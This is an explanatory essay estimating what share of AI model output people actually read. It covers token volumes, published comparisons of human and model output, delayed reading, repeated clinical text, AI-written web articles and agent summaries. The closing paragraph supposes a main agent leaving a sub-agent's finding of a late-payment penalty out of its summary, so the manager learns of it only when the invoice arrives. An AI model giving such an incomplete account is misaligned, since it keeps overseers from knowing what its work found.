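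The same limit barely applies to very short requests. In the middle case, other software uses about 62 trillion tokens a day. If it used them all for checks of 500 tokens each, such as deciding whether an email is spam, it would produce 124 billion outputs a day instead of 12 billion. If people read 1% of those, the share of all outputs read would fall to about 8%, half of the low estimate. The token count would change less, because a verdict of a few words adds very little text.

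If we count tokens, the output share matters most. In the table, we assume that people read 2.7 trillion tokens a day however much the models write. That is reasonable if any extra output is reasoning or commands. If the models wrote longer answers and people read them just as thoroughly, the share read would stay the same.

### Published estimates

No one appears to have published an estimate of how much AI output goes unread. Studies of code review report the share of pull requests that get reviewed, but pull requests are a small part of AI output. The nearest estimates for AI as a whole compare how much text people and models produce.

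Thompson puts human output at 16,000 words per person per day, about 13,000 of them spoken. At 1.33 tokens per word,

16,000 × 1.33 × 8.3 billion ≈ 176 trillion tokens a day.

In February 2026 he projected that AI models would produce more than this by June. He estimated their output from companies' announcements where possible and inferred some of the rest from revenue or the number of chips.

The projection depends on how much of a reported total is output. If the world volume is 400 trillion tokens a day, Thompson's 25% share gives 100 trillion output tokens, which is less than the 176 trillion that people say and write. A 3.3% share gives 13 trillion, less than a tenth of the human total. Thompson's ratio is meant for chat, and he acknowledges that agents and coding use proportionally more input. Even an accurate comparison of how much models and people produce wouldn't show what share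 of model output goes unread, because a large volume could be fully read and a small one mostly unread.

*Output per frontier AI model*, a page on the same website, quotes a remark from December 2025 that one AI company might be generating on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day. If "generating" means output alone, that company was already close to the middle case's 13.1 trillion for the whole world a year later. The world's total could then be 40 trillion or more, and if people still read 2.7 trillion tokens, they would be reading at most 7%. The speaker may have meant input as well, since companies often use such words loosely, but the remark is a serious reason to think that the middle case's 21% is too high.

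*Information throughput of biological humans and frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a much lower figure. It puts the collective output of leading models at about 10 million tokens a second, or 0.86 trillion a day, and converts this to roughly 100 megabits a second to compare it with human communication. A billion people could read a day's output in under three minutes if they divided it among themselves. The post took its numbers from an AI research tool and notes that its author had not carefully checked the answer. It is also older, so growth probably explains some of the difference. Like Thompson's comparison, it doesn't estimate how much of the output people read.

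### Text that someone reads later

Any count of unread outputs depends on when we stop counting. Suppose that a program writes a report about a factory's machines every night, and that each report has a 2% chance of being opened in any given week. The chance that somebody has read a particular report after *w* weeks is

1 − 0.98^*w*.

That means 8% of the reports had been read after four weeks and 65% after a year. A provider that published its unread share at the end of each month would count most of these reports as unread, although engineers might need them after a breakdown in the autumn. The estimates above have no cutoff date because the evidence isn't good enough to separate same-day reading from later reading.

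Some unread output repeats text that people have already read elsewhere. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) traced the origin of 2.51 billion output tokens from a system that turns patients' records into structured data. Text copied exactly from the source records made up 67.5% of the tokens, and text that the model wrote and that appeared only once made up 6.7%. A clinician who had read all the original records would already have seen the words in most of the output. That output still counts as unread under the definition used here, but the clinician would miss much less by not reading it than if it were all new. Reading everything would take about 132,000 hours, while reading only the unique text that the model wrote would take about 9,000.

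### Text for other people

A travel company might ask a model for 500 hotel descriptions and publish them without reading them. If at least one visitor reads each description, all 500 outputs count as read. A description with a million readers still counts as one output, so the share of outputs read does not measure how much influence the text has.

Much of this text probably has a small audience. About half of new online articles, blog posts and listicles were mainly AI-generated in May 2026, a share that had barely changed for more than a year, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). The figure comes from the marketing agency Graphite. But only 14% of the articles that ranked in Google search were AI-written in another Graphite report, which the magazine Relevant describes. If both figures covered the same population of articles, an AI-written one would be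 about

14 ÷ 86 ≈ 0.16

times as likely to rank as a human-written one, or roughly one sixth. The samples may differ, though, and Graphite's source leaves out sites that block crawlers or charge for access. Its detector also labelled 4.2% of human writing as AI in tests. An article that doesn't rank can still find readers through social media or a newsletter, so these figures suggest a smaller audience without showing that there is none.

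### Summaries and other models as readers

People often read an agent's summary instead of its work. The estimates above count the summary as read and the rest as unread. If reading the summary counted as reading the whole job, and people read the summary for three out of four jobs, the share of agents' outputs read would rise from 15% to 75%. The share of all outputs read would rise only from 35% to about 40%, because agents produce few of them.

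Models read a growing share of what other models write. In a long job, the main agent may condense the reports of several sub-agents into a single answer. Suppose a sub-agent checks forty supplier contracts and reports that one contains a heavy penalty for late payment. If the main agent leaves that out, the manager who asked won't learn about the penalty until the invoice arrives.
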